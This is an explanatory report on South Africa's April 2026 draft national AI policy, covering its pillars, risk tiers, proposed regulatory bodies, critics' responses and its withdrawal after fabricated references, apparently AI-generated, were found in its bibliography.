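Malatsi withdrew the April 2026 draft after sixteen days. It is still the most detailed public account of what the government wants to do about AI, because DCDT has not released the redraft. Khumbudzo Ntshavheni, a minister in the Presidency, announced on 2 April that Cabinet had approved the draft at its combined meeting of 25 March and 1 April, according to SAnews' *Draft AI policy approved for publication for public comment* (2026). The comment period was to run from 10 April to 10 June.

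The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies summed up its vision as "AI for inclusive economic growth, job creation, cost reduction, and a developing Africa". It named education, healthcare and agriculture as the critical sectors, and saw AI in public administration as a way to improve all three.

DCDT then compared four ways of governing AI:

- Putting ethics first would build public trust but could slow innovation.
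- Flexible rules, which officials adjust as they learn, would attract start-ups but could let risks go unnoticed.
- Concentrating on economic growth would help industries such as mining but could widen inequality.
- Following international standards would bring in investment but might not suit local needs.

DCDT concluded that a combination of all four would be ideal, depending on the sector. It did not settle which should take priority when they conflict in the ways it had just described. For example, if a hospital wanted to try a diagnostic system before anyone had fully tested it for bias, an ethics-first regulator would make it wait, while a flexible one would let it start under supervision. DCDT did not specify which approach health regulators should follow.

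### The six pillars

The published text has six pillars, whereas reports of the February briefing gave five or fourteen. Each pillar is divided into building blocks, and each block has a list of proposed measures. DCDT also listed six principles of responsible AI: fairness, inclusiveness, transparency, reliability and safety, privacy and security, and accountability.

*Capacity and talent development* covers skills and digital infrastructure. DCDT wanted schools to teach AI from the earliest years, with ethics and the humanities alongside the technical subjects. It proposed standard AI qualifications, support for self-taught people, mobile training centres and programmes for South Africans abroad to pass on their skills. It also called for research into AI's likely effect on jobs in finance, agriculture, mining and logistics. MPs had asked for such an assessment in February, but DCDT had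 evidently not yet done it.

*AI for inclusive growth and job creation* is mostly about money for researchers and small companies. DCDT proposed an AI Innovation Fund based on a Canadian model, but did not say how much money it would have. It also proposed start-up programmes like Singapore's, tax breaks, and credits for computing time. It wanted to review exchange controls so that companies could sell their inventions abroad and bring the proceeds home more easily. Proposed legal exemptions would let the state buy directly from small businesses and from start-ups led by women or young people. The exemptions would help companies that lose out in large tenders, but competitive tendering exists partly to prevent corruption, and DCDT did not explain what safeguard would replace it.

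*Responsible governance* covers security, privacy and professional conduct. DCDT wanted cybersecurity rules for AI systems, legal remedies for victims of deepfakes, and protection for children against advertising and game-like features that exploit their behaviour. Every organisation using AI would have to name an official or entity to answer for the results. AI professionals would get a code of conduct once the term "AI professional" was defined.

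The privacy measures contradict each other. DCDT called for strict enforcement of POPIA and for organisations to collect as little personal data as possible, but under the previous pillar it had proposed treating data as a "public good". It first limited this to data that are neither private nor regulated, then in the next sentence applied the term to "local personal data" because such data provide market intelligence. If a clinic's patient records were a public good in that sense, companies could argue for access that POPIA is meant to restrict. DCDT may have meant only anonymous data, but it did not say so.

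A proposal on copyright has a similar problem. DCDT was concerned about developers using copyrighted works to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and proposed mandatory watermarking as a remedy. A watermark can help people recognise machine-generated text or pictures, but it does not show a novelist whether a company trained its model on her books, or get her paid.

*Ethical and inclusive AI* deals with discrimination. Developers would train systems on data representing the whole population and test them often for bias. The state would invest in African datasets, and independent experts would certify high-stakes systems and publish their audits. DCDT also wanted mandatory gender and human rights impact assessments "for all AI systems". Taken literally, that would include low-risk systems such as spam filters, although DCDT had promised controls in proportion to risk.

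*Cultural preservation and international integration* included DCDT's plans for real-time translation across all twelve official languages, research on language models for neglected African languages, and AI tools to digitise indigenous languages, music, art and literature. Developers would get easier access to material held by public broadcasters, which could greatly help with languages that have little text online. South African Sign Language, one of the twelve official languages, needs systems that can interpret and produce video, but DCDT did not discuss this. The Khoi and San languages that officials apparently mentioned in February are not official languages, so they would depend on the more general plans.

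DCDT based this pillar on ubuntu, an African philosophy of interdependence and shared responsibility. The pillar's international measures included research partnerships and shared cloud services within Africa. DCDT also proposed fair pay and psychological care for South Africans doing AI work for foreign companies. Large online platforms would have to assess the risks they create and accept independent audits, as they do under the EU's Digital Services Act.

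*Human-centred deployment* covered human control, transparency and the state's own use of AI. People would oversee critical decisions, and consumers could deal with a person instead of a machine "where feasible". Organisations would have to tell people in plain language when an AI system affected them. Foreign suppliers would have to meet local standards. DCDT planned pilot projects in medical diagnosis, personalised learning and traffic management, and wanted to hold public bodies to a higher standard than companies.

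DCDT also counted reinforcement learning with human feedback as a form of human oversight. In this training method, people compare a model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. This can make a system more helpful and less offensive, but it happens before anyone uses the system, so it does not put a doctor in charge of a particular diagnosis.

### Sorting AI by risk

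The draft proposed stricter rules for AI that could do more harm. It listed all four of its risk levels only in the three-year plan at the front of the document, which set out when the government would regulate each one. Examples of high-risk systems were scattered through the later chapters, but the draft did not define the other three levels or give examples of them.

The EU's AI Act, which DCDT named as an inspiration, also has four levels. The table compares the two sets of levels, with EU examples from Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

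| Level in the draft | What DCDT placed there | Nearest EU level, with an example |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | No examples | Unacceptable: social scoring by governments, which the Act bans |
| High | Credit scoring, law enforcement and healthcare; control of water systems, energy grids and emergency responses; "consumer decision-making systems" | High: automated recruitment software, which faces the strictest duties |
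| Medium | No examples | Limited: chatbots and deepfakes, which face transparency rules |
| Low | No examples | Minimal: spam filters, which anyone may use freely |

Even the high-risk examples are hard to apply. Healthcare includes software that detects tumours and software that reminds patients of appointments, and only the first seems dangerous enough for special rules. A "consumer decision-making system" could mean software that refuses loans or software that recommends films. DCDT did not specify who would classify a system or whether a company could appeal the classification. It also wrote that some highly capable foundation models (general-purpose models that developers use to build other products) pose unpredictable risks and need their own thresholds, but it did not propose any.

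The most serious gap is at the highest risk level, "unacceptable", because the government planned to deal with those risks first. The EU bans practices at this level. DCDT wrote only that it would publish requirements "to address unacceptable risks", so it is unclear whether it intended to ban anything. It expressed concern about AI that manipulates children or undermines democracy, but did not classify either as an unacceptable risk.

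The EU has spent longer on the same task and has still had to postpone part of it. Its AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties starting at different times. A second law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed those dates when it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, education and access to essential services, now start on 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. Other parts of the EU AI Act are already in effect. National authorities received their enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, and companies must still support AI literacy among their staff, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act*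 (2026). From 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

DCDT had planned to have high-risk rules in place by the end of March 2027, eight months before the EU's new date for stand-alone systems. According to Data Protection Report, the EU delayed its rules partly to give a committee time to write the technical standards that show companies how to comply. DCDT's date was very optimistic because South Africa, unlike the EU, still had no binding law or list of high-risk uses. DCDT could have taken the EU's delay into account, since the European Commission had proposed it in November 2025.

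### How the rules would apply to a social grant

Suppose the government used an AI system to screen applications for social grants, the monthly payments it makes to people on low incomes. A mother applies for a child's grant just after her cousin has repaid a loan into her bank account. The system wrongly counts the repayment as income and recommends refusing the grant.

DCDT did not discuss social grants, but many of its measures would apply. Before using the system, the grants agency would have to be open about the purchase, test the system for bias, assess its effects on human rights and gender, train staff and name an official accountable for the results. Citizens would have a say in the design. An official would oversee the decision, and the agency would tell the mother in plain language that an AI system had affected her. She would be entitled to a clear explanation and could challenge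 the refusal, including through a proposed AI ombudsperson.

This would be better than an unexplained rejection, but how much it helped her would depend on details that DCDT left open. The first is how much the agency would have to explain, since DCDT required only "sufficient explainability". The agency could tell her that her income was above the limit, or it could identify the deposit that the system had counted as income. Both are explanations, but only the second would show her what to correct. DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa's Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also raises the question of what would count as sufficient.

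The draft left the role of officials uncertain. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies (DCDT) wrote that AI should not replace human decision-making, "particularly in critical government functions", and promised regular studies of when people should step in. But an official could have approved five hundred benefit refusals with one click, formally taking part in each decision without noticing any mistakes. DCDT could have prevented this by requiring an official to look at the evidence before every refusal. It also set no deadline for deciding challenges, though a long wait could leave an applicant without money for food.

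It is also unclear whether the system would count as high-risk. Grants are not among DCDT's examples, though the stricter standard for public bodies would probably provide most of the same protection. The EU's high-risk list includes access to essential services, and the European Commission uses an application for public benefits to illustrate how hard it can be to tell whether an AI system has treated someone unfairly.

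The agency might even argue that its software was not AI. Unlike the 2024 framework, the April 2026 draft defines AI, but only circularly, as the combination of "artificial" and "intelligence". DCDT added that AI systems learn, make predictions and help people decide. A program that just adds up bank deposits and compares the total with a fixed limit does not learn, so it could fall outside the rules even though it would make the same mistake about the mother's income.

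In any case, she could not have relied on the policy in court, because it would not have been binding.

### The three-year plan

DCDT planned to introduce the policy in stages, beginning with the greatest risks.

| Year | Planned steps |
|---|---|
| Year 1 (2025/26) | Finalise the policy; publish draft requirements for unacceptable risks; start work on national guidelines |
| Year 2 (2026/27) | Publish the guidelines; put high-risk requirements into effect; publish draft requirements for medium and low risks; adopt sector strategies; begin designing the new institutions and secure funding |
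| Year 3 (2027/28) | Carry out everything that remains, updated for changes in the technology |

Year 1 had ended ten days before DCDT published the plan, so it was already too late to complete that year's main step on schedule. Officials had told MPs in February that they would finish that step in 2026/27, but DCDT did not put this more realistic date in the document. Officials most likely wrote the plan in 2025, while the draft was waiting for ministers, and did not update it.

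The mistake confused some readers. Fasken's *South Africa Publishes Draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for Public Comment* (2026) correctly placed the process in Year 2 and expected the final policy by the end of that year. Webber Wentzel's *Draft national AI policy* (2026), published on 21 April, advised organisations not to treat Year 1 as purely administrative, although Year 1 had ended three weeks earlier. Michalsons expected the rules on unacceptable risk by late 2026 and reported that, according to DCDT, the final policy would be ready by October.

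The late start also left the government with too much to do in Year 2. By March 2027, it would have had to finish the policy, catch up on the rules for unacceptable risks and bring the high-risk rules into effect.

The timing was also a problem, because DCDT planned to bring the high-risk rules into effect in the same year that it began designing and seeking funding for the institutions that would enforce them. Existing regulators could have enforced some rules in the meantime, but only within their current powers. DCDT did not identify which Acts would give them authority over AI in hospitals, for example.

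After the three years, DCDT would review the policy every three years, or sooner if the technology or the law changed significantly. The option of an early review is important because AI changes quickly, and parts of the draft already looked dated. Its introduction to deep learning listed three kinds of neural network but omitted the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots.

### Computing power and foreign technology

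South Africa has little of the computing power that advanced AI requires. DLA Piper described outdated networks, data prices among the highest in Africa, and shortages of water and electricity. DCDT proposed national data centres, shared supercomputers for start-ups and researchers, and regional "AI factories". It also wanted to provide faster mobile and fibre networks, connect remote areas by satellite, and recognise internet access as a socio-economic right. Because data centres use a lot of electricity and water, it proposed securing supplies for them and offering favourable energy terms to those built in the country.

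All this would be expensive, and DCDT did not estimate the cost. As a cheaper alternative, it proposed renting computing power from international cloud companies, which would also reduce the strain on the local electricity supply. It recommended prioritising investments that use these services.

Directly below that recommendation, DCDT set out "a contrary view" that relying on foreign infrastructure puts sensitive South African data at risk, so the country should invest in its own and plan to reduce its dependence on American and Chinese hardware. TechCentral presented this passage as a candid admission by the government, but its quotation began just after the words that label it a contrary view. DCDT did accept part of the argument in its introduction to the same measures, where it wrote that foreign infrastructure raises security concerns and that the country also needs its own. It seems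 to have wanted both foreign and local infrastructure, without deciding which data or services each should host.

MPs had asked in February whether data about South Africans should stay in the country. DCDT's answer was similarly divided. It called data sovereignty, meaning the country's control over its own data, "essential" in public procurement, and warned against a repeat of colonial-era extraction, this time of data. But it also wanted data to cross borders more easily, especially in finance, online trade, logistics and healthcare. The two aims are compatible if the rules distinguish between kinds of data. For example, a country could let a courier company process delivery addresses abroad but require medical records to stay at home. DCDT promised "clear protocols" but did not make this distinction.

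Building data centres in South Africa would solve only part of the sovereignty problem. TechCentral pointed out that the country would still need a source for the equipment inside them. A data centre in Johannesburg can keep records in the country while an American company runs it, or while it depends on Chinese machines. A policy on sovereignty therefore needs to address location, ownership and the source of the hardware separately.

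The lack of answers matters because foreign companies are already investing. Adams (2026), in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused*, noted that Microsoft planned to spend R5.4 billion on cloud and AI infrastructure by the end of 2027. Huawei, which has three data centres in the country, was offering models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with its cloud services, reportedly for less than a tenth of rivals' prices in some cases. Adams argued that the government should set minimum terms for large foreign investments in computing, such as control over data and the transfer of technology, and suggested applying them to investments above R500 million.

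Adams was right that the draft contained no such terms, and that contracts signed now would be hard to change later. His claim about South Africa's bargaining power is weaker. He based it on the country's large data centre market and on its share of the world's reserves of platinum-group metals, about 88%, which some parts of the chip supply chain need. He did not show how badly chipmakers would suffer without South African supplies, and mining companies, rather than the government, sell the metals. Strict terms might also drive investors to other countries, leaving South Africa with less computing power.

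Business Report (2026) quoted a man named Gumede, who complained that DCDT preferred partnerships with global technology companies to funding local innovators. He suggested that five to ten of the country's leading AI experts set the criteria for grants. His complaint was somewhat unfair, since DCDT had proposed a fund, grants and tax breaks for local companies. But without a budget, nobody could tell how much support those companies would receive.

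### Was the wording too vague?

Lawyers objected mainly that the draft did not tell organisations what they would have to do. In Werksmans' *Speak now or forever hold your peace* (2026), Ahmore Burger-Smidt argued that DCDT had borrowed the EU's language of risk but left its content to later regulations and sector strategies. She also criticised the word "sufficient" in "sufficient explainability", because those who interpret it may care less about individual rights. People in Britain have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions, and she feared that South Africa would accept a weaker standard.

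DLA Piper noted that DCDT had also left open what audits would involve, what penalties would apply, how the companies that build, sell and use an AI system would share responsibility for it, and whether those companies could use contracts to avoid liability.

DCDT had anticipated this complaint in a note at the front of the document, explaining that phrases such as "establish guidelines/standards" were "purposefully open-ended" because it wanted industry and specialists to help define them. It called the draft a work in progress and argued that a national policy should set out principles, not cover every aspect of AI. Baker McKenzie (2026) welcomed this approach as a valuable chance for businesses to shape the rules.

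The defence is convincing for technical details that differ between sectors. A bias test for a lending system would not work for a system that reads X-rays, and banks and radiologists know more than DCDT about how to design the tests for their own fields. Writing such details into a national policy would also make them harder to update.

The case for leaving details open is much less convincing for the levels of risk. A company that made recruitment software could not tell from the draft whether its product was high-risk, so it had no specific proposal to support or oppose. DCDT could have published a provisional list for each level and asked what to add or remove, which would have kept the matter open while giving people something to comment on. It had already consulted the public on general principles, in the 2024 framework, and received only 32 submissions.

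Webber Wentzel advised clients to propose their own definitions of high-risk uses, since these would probably carry more weight than general objections. The advice is sensible, but an open-ended draft favours organisations such as banks, which can pay lawyers to write definitions that suit them, over the people they refuse loans, who usually cannot.

DCDT marked five provisions in the draft as "OPTION". Three of them begin with what the policy "advocates for", but each gives a different approach: broad principles over detailed rules, fixed limits within which organisations may act, or putting the reduction of inequality first. A regulator could combine these approaches, but DCDT did not explain how, or which should prevail in a conflict.

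The other two options were new legislation in some sectors and a licence for high-risk AI. A company would need the licence before putting its system into use, which would probably affect businesses more than anything else in the draft. DCDT was right to ask the public about the licence before deciding. But it gave the idea a single line and did not estimate the cost or indicate which standards bodies would be involved or how long a company would have to wait.

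## The public bodies the draft would have created

DCDT's draft would have created seven new public bodies to oversee AI, hear complaints, pay compensation and coordinate the government's own plans. TechCentral called the draft "a bureaucrat's dream" on the day it appeared.

| Proposed body | Task and powers | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Commission, or National AI Office | Coordinate the policy, bring interested groups together and monitor progress | Left open |
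| AI Ethics Board | "Enforce ethical governance" on bias, privacy and fairness | Possibly a non-profit company |
| AI Regulatory Authority | Monitor compliance, audit AI systems, issue certifications, and assess effects on gender and human rights | Not stated |
| AI Ombudsperson Office | Let people challenge AI decisions and receive redress | Not stated |
| AI Insurance Superfund | Compensate those harmed by AI when liability is hard to determine | Modelled on the Road Accident Fund |
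| National AI Safety Institute | Advance safety research with foreign counterparts and write guidelines | Not stated |
| Integrated AI-Powered Monitoring Centre | Monitor services across government and society to make them more efficient | Not stated |

The draft may have proposed more than seven bodies. The Stellenbosch economist Fourie (2026) counted at least eight in *Putting AI to work for South Africans* but did not list them. DCDT also proposed a forum of existing regulators and, in a later chapter, an "independent oversight body" to certify high-stakes AI, which may be the same body as the Regulatory Authority.

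### Whom they would answer to, and who would pay

The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies did not decide how independent the Commission and the Ethics Board would be. Each could be a public entity under government influence or a more independent non-profit company with some public funding. The department wrote that the choice would depend on the body's relationship with the department, which is circular because that relationship is what needs deciding. It used the same sentence for both bodies, so the entry on the Commission refers to "the Board". Schutters (2026) warned in *Can ubuntu principles reshape South Africa’s AI governance landscape?* that this vagueness left room for political interference.

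For the other five bodies, DCDT did not specify who would appoint their leaders, who could dismiss them or who they would report to. The omission matters most for the Authority and the Ombudsperson, which would sometimes have to rule against government departments.

DCDT also did not name an Act under which any of the bodies would operate, and it mentioned new AI legislation only as an option for some sectors. The Safety Institute could probably start without a new law, since the government can pay researchers to write guidelines. But the Authority would need statutory powers to inspect a bank's software without the bank's consent, and the Ombudsperson would need them to order the bank to change a decision.

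DCDT gave no cost for any of the seven bodies and still had to secure the money for them. Its list of the funding the policy would need covers infrastructure, start-up support and research grants, but none of the new bodies. The SEIAS assessment should have examined who would bear the costs, but the gazetted text includes no figures from it.

### The fund and the monitoring centre

The Superfund was the most unusual proposal. It addresses the problem that several companies may have contributed to an AI system, and each can blame the others for harm. If a diagnostic tool misses a tumour, the hospital may blame the developer, and the developer may blame a third company's data. A fund could pay the patient without waiting for a court to decide who is liable.

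The Road Accident Fund compensates people injured on the roads with money from a fuel levy, so drivers pay roughly in line with how much they drive. It is an awkward model for the proposed AI fund because AI has no obvious equivalent to fuel on which to charge a levy. DCDT did not specify whether developers, companies that use AI or taxpayers would pay. Fourie objected that DCDT had also ignored the Road Accident Fund's accumulated deficit, claims backlog and troubled governance.

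If the fund pays only when liability is unclear, companies also have an incentive to keep poor records of how their systems work, since this could shift the bill to the fund. DCDT could have guarded against this by requiring companies to keep adequate records and letting the fund recover its money from any that did not.

DCDT described the Monitoring Centre as a tool for efficiency whose scope was service delivery in every sector "of government and society". Elsewhere in the draft, it proposed a mechanism to combine data from different sources into "a complete security and activity view". The campaign group Free SA told Parliament that centralised monitoring and merging data could expand state surveillance, according to Channelwise's *Free SA highlights the dangers of overregulating AI*. Free SA had good reason to raise this, because although DCDT promised elsewhere to enforce POPIA, it set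 no limits on which data the centre could collect or who could see them.

### One refused loan, several offices

Because the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies named credit scoring as a high-risk use, a bank whose AI system refused someone a loan would have to tell the applicant that an AI system had affected them and explain the result in terms they could understand.

If the explanation did not satisfy her, she would probably go to the Ombudsperson. DCDT described that office in a single sentence, so it is unclear whether she would have to complain to the bank first, whether the office's findings would bind the bank, or whether either side could appeal. "Redress" might mean a new decision by a person, money or an apology.

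Other offices could also have a claim to her case, depending on what had gone wrong:

- If the system counted a debt that she had already repaid, the mistake would concern her personal information. That is the Information Regulator's area.
- If the bank had treated her unfairly as a customer, the case would seem to belong to the Financial Sector Conduct Authority. DCDT gave financial regulators responsibility for AI "in fintech" (financial technology), but did not specify whether this includes an ordinary bank's scoring system.
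- If the system gave lower scores to people of her race or from her neighbourhood, the Regulatory Authority could audit it for fairness. The Ethics Board would deal with bias too, and DCDT also wanted the South African Human Rights Commission to address biases in AI systems.
- If her lender were a mobile network rather than a bank, ICASA could become involved. DCDT wanted it to require assessments of high-risk algorithms that its licence holders use.

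One refusal can raise several of these issues at once. Suppose the system used the location of the nurse's phone to predict whether she would repay. Location is personal information, and in South African cities it is still closely linked to race, because apartheid governments forced people of different races to live in separate areas. She would then have a complaint about privacy, discrimination and fair lending.

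DCDT did not give any office the lead in such a case or explain what would happen if two offices disagreed. If the Authority had certified the scoring system as fair and the Ombudsperson then found that it discriminated against the nurse, the bank would presumably point to its certificate. Werksmans similarly asked whether the Information Regulator, the Authority or the Ethics Board would take charge of privacy, and argued that the answer would shape the whole system of AI oversight.

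The draft also did not mention the National Credit Regulator, which oversees lenders, even though credit scoring was one of the draft's main examples of high-risk AI.

The Superfund would probably not help the nurse, since it is clear that the bank refused the loan. She might have a claim if the bank blamed its software supplier and the supplier blamed a credit bureau's records. Even then, she would have to show what she lost because of the refusal, which is much harder than adding up the medical bills from a car crash.

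### One regulator or several?

The draft that DCDT published on 10 April included an AI Regulatory Authority. In February, Mlindi Mashologu had told MPs that AI was "not going to be regulated by one entity", as Mzekandaba reported, and observers took this to mean that existing regulators would oversee AI. Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) expected a sector-specific framework, in which regulators would probably judge AI by the accountability rules they already applied. On 9 April, TechCabal described the policy under the heading "No super-regulator".

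Read literally, the draft does not contradict Mashologu. ICASA would oversee AI in telecoms and broadcasting, the Information Regulator would protect personal data, the Competition Commission would oversee fairness in digital markets, and the financial regulators would continue to regulate the financial sector. The Authority would not replace any of them, so AI would still have more than one regulator.

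A National AI Regulatory Forum run by DCDT, rather than the proposed Authority, would coordinate the regulators. The forum's members would be ICASA, the Information Regulator, the Competition Commission, the Reserve Bank, the Financial Sector Conduct Authority, the state's main research council and the trade department. Neither the Authority nor the Human Rights Commission is listed as a member. The National AI Commission would coordinate the wider policy.

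The Authority would therefore have been an additional regulator, auditing and certifying AI in every sector, including those that already have a regulator. MPs who heard in February that existing regulators would divide the work had little reason to expect this. The day after that briefing, DCDT mentioned an ethics board and an ombudsperson at its conference, but creating an advisory ethics board is a much smaller step than creating an authority that certifies AI.

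The draft's wording suggests that officials had not agreed on the question. The body listed as a Regulatory *Authority* becomes a Regulatory *Council* in the next section, which covers how regulators would work together. A council could be a committee of existing regulators, which would fit Mashologu's description much better. DCDT also gave itself the task of overseeing "AI regulatory compliance", which the Authority would monitor too, so the department would both promote AI and police it.

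DCDT could have reconciled the two models fairly easily. It could have limited the Authority to cases that no existing regulator covers, such as software that screens tenants for private landlords. Or it could have had the Authority employ specialist auditors and lend them to other regulators that needed to examine an AI system. DCDT proposed "shared audit infrastructure" for regulators, but did not connect that idea with the Authority.

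### Would the new bodies drive away investment?

Stafford Masie, who invests in South African AI start-ups and in energy projects for data centres, made this argument in an open letter that TechCentral published on 16 April. Two of his AI start-up investments had succeeded and three had failed. In his experience, companies failed for lack of affordable computing power, reliable electricity and venture funding, and he had watched founders leave for the Netherlands, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and even Rwanda. He objected that DCDT wanted seven institutions "before a single rand of public money" had gone to computing infrastructure.

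Masie thought the delay would be costly because South Africa's electricity surplus was temporary. Peak demand in March was about 26.5 gigawatts, he wrote, while available capacity regularly exceeded 28. Many planned American data centres faced delays for lack of power, and South Africa could attract some of that investment, but only until its old coal-fired power stations declined and the surplus disappeared. He wanted infrastructure and incentives to come before regulation, or at least alongside it, and proposed replacing the seven bodies with one National AI Office that would have its own budget and report directly to the minister.

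Masie stood to gain from some of the incentives he recommended, though he was open about his investments. His argument about priorities is strong. An ethics board does not help a start-up that cannot afford computing time, and officials who spend two years setting up institutions have less time to work on electricity contracts for data centres. He also credited DCDT for its plans on local data, indigenous languages and sector working groups, so he was not opposed to having a policy.

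Fourie's argument that the policy "regulates a vacuum" is less convincing. South Africa may build little AI, but its people and companies already use a lot of it. In a Bureau for Economic Research survey that Fourie cites, 95% of managers and professionals used AI in their working week. The 358 respondents were readers of the bureau's website who chose to take part, so the national figure is certainly lower. Still, a bank in Johannesburg can use software from California to refuse someone a loan, and the applicant needs protection whether or not South Africa has an AI industry.

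Free SA argued that audits, certification and requirements to explain AI decisions would impose disproportionate costs on new firms. After Malatsi withdrew the draft, two writers from the Free Market Foundation developed the case against regulation. On 9 May, Zulu (2026) argued in *Why the Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft AI Policy is Justified* that large companies can absorb complicated rules while start-ups cannot, so regulation may protect the firms it is meant to restrain. Fourie made the same point about a Cape Town start-up with three engineers.

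This is a good argument for exempting small companies from some duties, or for having the state pay for their audits, but not for leaving credit-scoring systems unaudited.

Martin van Staden, the foundation's head of policy, went further in African Liberty's *South Africa’s Restrictive AI Policy Entrenches Stagnation* (2026), arguing that South Africa did not need an AI policy at all. In his view, the United States had regulated lightly and led the world in AI, while Europe had regulated heavily and fallen behind, and South Africa, with slow growth and high unemployment, was in an even worse position to follow Europe's approach. The comparison is suggestive, but American companies also have far more capital and had a long lead in computing before the EU passed its AI Act, so it is hard to know how much of the gap comes from regulation.

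Zulu and van Staden would both rely on markets instead. Competition works when customers can recognise a bad product and go elsewhere. The nurse can apply to another bank, but she cannot see whether the first bank's system misjudged her, and the second bank may buy its scores from the same supplier.

### Duplication, skills and redress

On 13 April, Werksmans predicted that adding seven new bodies to the existing regulators would lead to "overlap, turf disputes, and diluted accountability". The nurse's case suggests the prediction was right. When six regulators each have a partial duty to act, each has an excuse to wait for the other five, which a regulator with a clear duty would not have.

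Kaveer Beharee, the founder of a company called Ubiquity AI, objected that the draft relied too much on existing regulators. He told Schutters that they already lacked the staff and technical knowledge to enforce laws such as POPIA, so making them responsible for AI as well would achieve little. He wanted "an independent, properly funded AI regulatory authority with prosecutorial power", and called the policy "a joke" without one. DCDT did propose to use existing regulators, but it also proposed the new bodies that Masie thought were too many.

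DCDT shared some of Beharee's concerns, writing that regulators often struggled to keep up with AI and that the country lacked laws and institutions designed for problems such as algorithmic bias. A regulator set up to supervise banks or broadcasters may have no mandate over recruitment software and no staff who can test it. Michalsons' *South African AI policy guidance and overview* accepts that the plan could fragment the rules, stretch scarce AI skills and create barriers for start-ups, but argues that somebody has to be accountable for carrying out the policy.

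Much of this dispute depends on the shortage of skills, which supports part of each side's case. If only a few dozen people in the country can audit a complex AI system, it makes little sense for every regulator to try to hire its own auditors. That favours a central team of the kind Beharee wanted. But the shortage also counts against creating seven bodies, which would compete for those people with one another, with the existing regulators and with banks that pay more.

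Fourie used a theoretical model by Jin and colleagues to warn about regulators that lack capacity. In the model, a regulator uses AI to monitor companies that also use AI. If the regulator's skill is below a certain level, extra monitoring produces more cases without reducing harm, because the companies change their behaviour faster than the regulator can follow. The number of offices is therefore a poor measure of protection, though the model cannot show whether South African regulators are above or below that level.

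After the withdrawal, Fourie proposed halving the number of new bodies and moving the ethics, safety and ombudsperson functions into existing institutions where these had the mandate. Statistics South Africa would measure AI use instead of the Monitoring Centre. For each remaining new body, the policy itself would set out how its leaders would be appointed and removed, cap its budget and fix a date for it to close. Fourie wanted these rules in place from the start because large technology companies have the expertise to influence a regulator that is still writing its own rules.

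Supporters of the Ombudsperson could accept most of this. They wanted a way for people to contest decisions, and the radio service Channel Africa presented the office as a means of seeking remedies when automated systems affect people's rights. For that, a complainant needs one address to write to, staff who will pass her case to the right regulator, and a deadline for an answer, none of which requires a separate institution.

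The draft would have allowed such an arrangement. DCDT noted that the National AI Commission's office could house some of the other bodies, so the seven might have ended up as a few units in one building, much like Masie's single office. Sharing premises and technical staff would save money, but the Ombudsperson would need separate leadership and protection from dismissal. Otherwise, the same office would be responsible for speeding up the government's use of AI and deciding complaints about it.

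## The invented references and the withdrawal of the draft

On 24 April 2026, two weeks into the comment period, the organisation Article One wrote to Malatsi about the reference list in the April 2026 draft. It listed six sources that it believed an AI tool had made up, according to MyBroadband's *Fake AI references in South African AI Policy* (2026). News24 published its own findings the next day, and on Sunday 26 April Malatsi announced that he was withdrawing the draft. The withdrawal became official only on 12 June.

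iAfrica reported that the letter had prompted News24's investigation. This is doubtful, because News24 already had replies from three journal editors and from DCDT when it published. More likely, two groups of readers found the problem separately within about two weeks, which suggests that it was not hard to find.

### How News24 tested the list

News24 reporters went through all 67 references for *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026) and concluded that at least six were made up, but could not establish the exact number. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies had labelled 28 of the 67 as submissions on the 2024 framework, from contributors such as Microsoft, Huawei, the state electricity company Eskom and the Information Regulator. Six false references are 9% of the whole list, but 15% of the 39 other works. DLA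 Piper put the share at "at least 10%" of the academic sources. That figure holds if it excluded the submissions, but is slightly too high for the whole list.

News24 published five examples.

| Journal named in the draft | Supposed subject | What News24 found |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Journal | Regulating AI in South Africa | No evidence that the journal exists |
| South African Journal of Philosophy | Legal frameworks for AI in South Africa | The managing editor, Dominic Griffiths, said the journal had published no such article |
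| Journal of African Law | Digital rights and AI governance in Africa | The article is not in the issue cited and does not seem to be in any other journal |
| AI & Society | AI ethics in emerging economies, with South Africa as the example | The editor-in-chief, Karamjit Gill, could not locate the article, and it was not on Google Scholar |
| Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy | AI and social justice in South Africa | The managing editor, Louise Simpson, said no issue contained the article |

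The Stellenbosch economist Johan Fourie checked three references for News24 and concluded that they did not exist. He then asked an AI tool about them, and it could not find them either. The second check adds little, since AI tools can miss real references and confirm fake ones, but his own search and the editors' replies are good evidence.

DCDT listed an article called "Legal Frameworks for AI in South Africa: Balancing Innovation and Accountability", by A. Burman and K. Sewpersadh, as published in the South African Journal of Philosophy in 2022 (volume 41, issue 2, pages 207 to 217). The journal is real, so looking up its name would not have exposed the problem. But any reader could have checked that issue's contents page for an article starting on page 207 and searched for the exact title on Google Scholar. If both searches failed, an email to the editor would have settled the matter.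 Griffiths told News24 that nobody called Burman had ever published in the journal.

An official who spent five minutes on each of the 67 references would have finished in under six hours.

Missing links were also a clue to which references to check first. None of the five false references has a web link or a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles, although most of the other journal articles on the list have one or the other. Two more articles share the same pattern of a South African subject, exact page numbers and no link. They were supposedly published in the African Journal of Public Affairs and the African Journal of Science, Technology, Innovation and Development. A missing link does not prove that an article is false, and News24 did not include either article in its examples, but both are obvious candidates for a further check.

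### Why AI tools make up sources

A chatbot's language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, based on patterns in its training text. References follow a regular pattern of surname, year, title, journal and page numbers, so a model can produce a correctly formatted reference, with a real journal's name and a believable volume number, to an article that does not exist.

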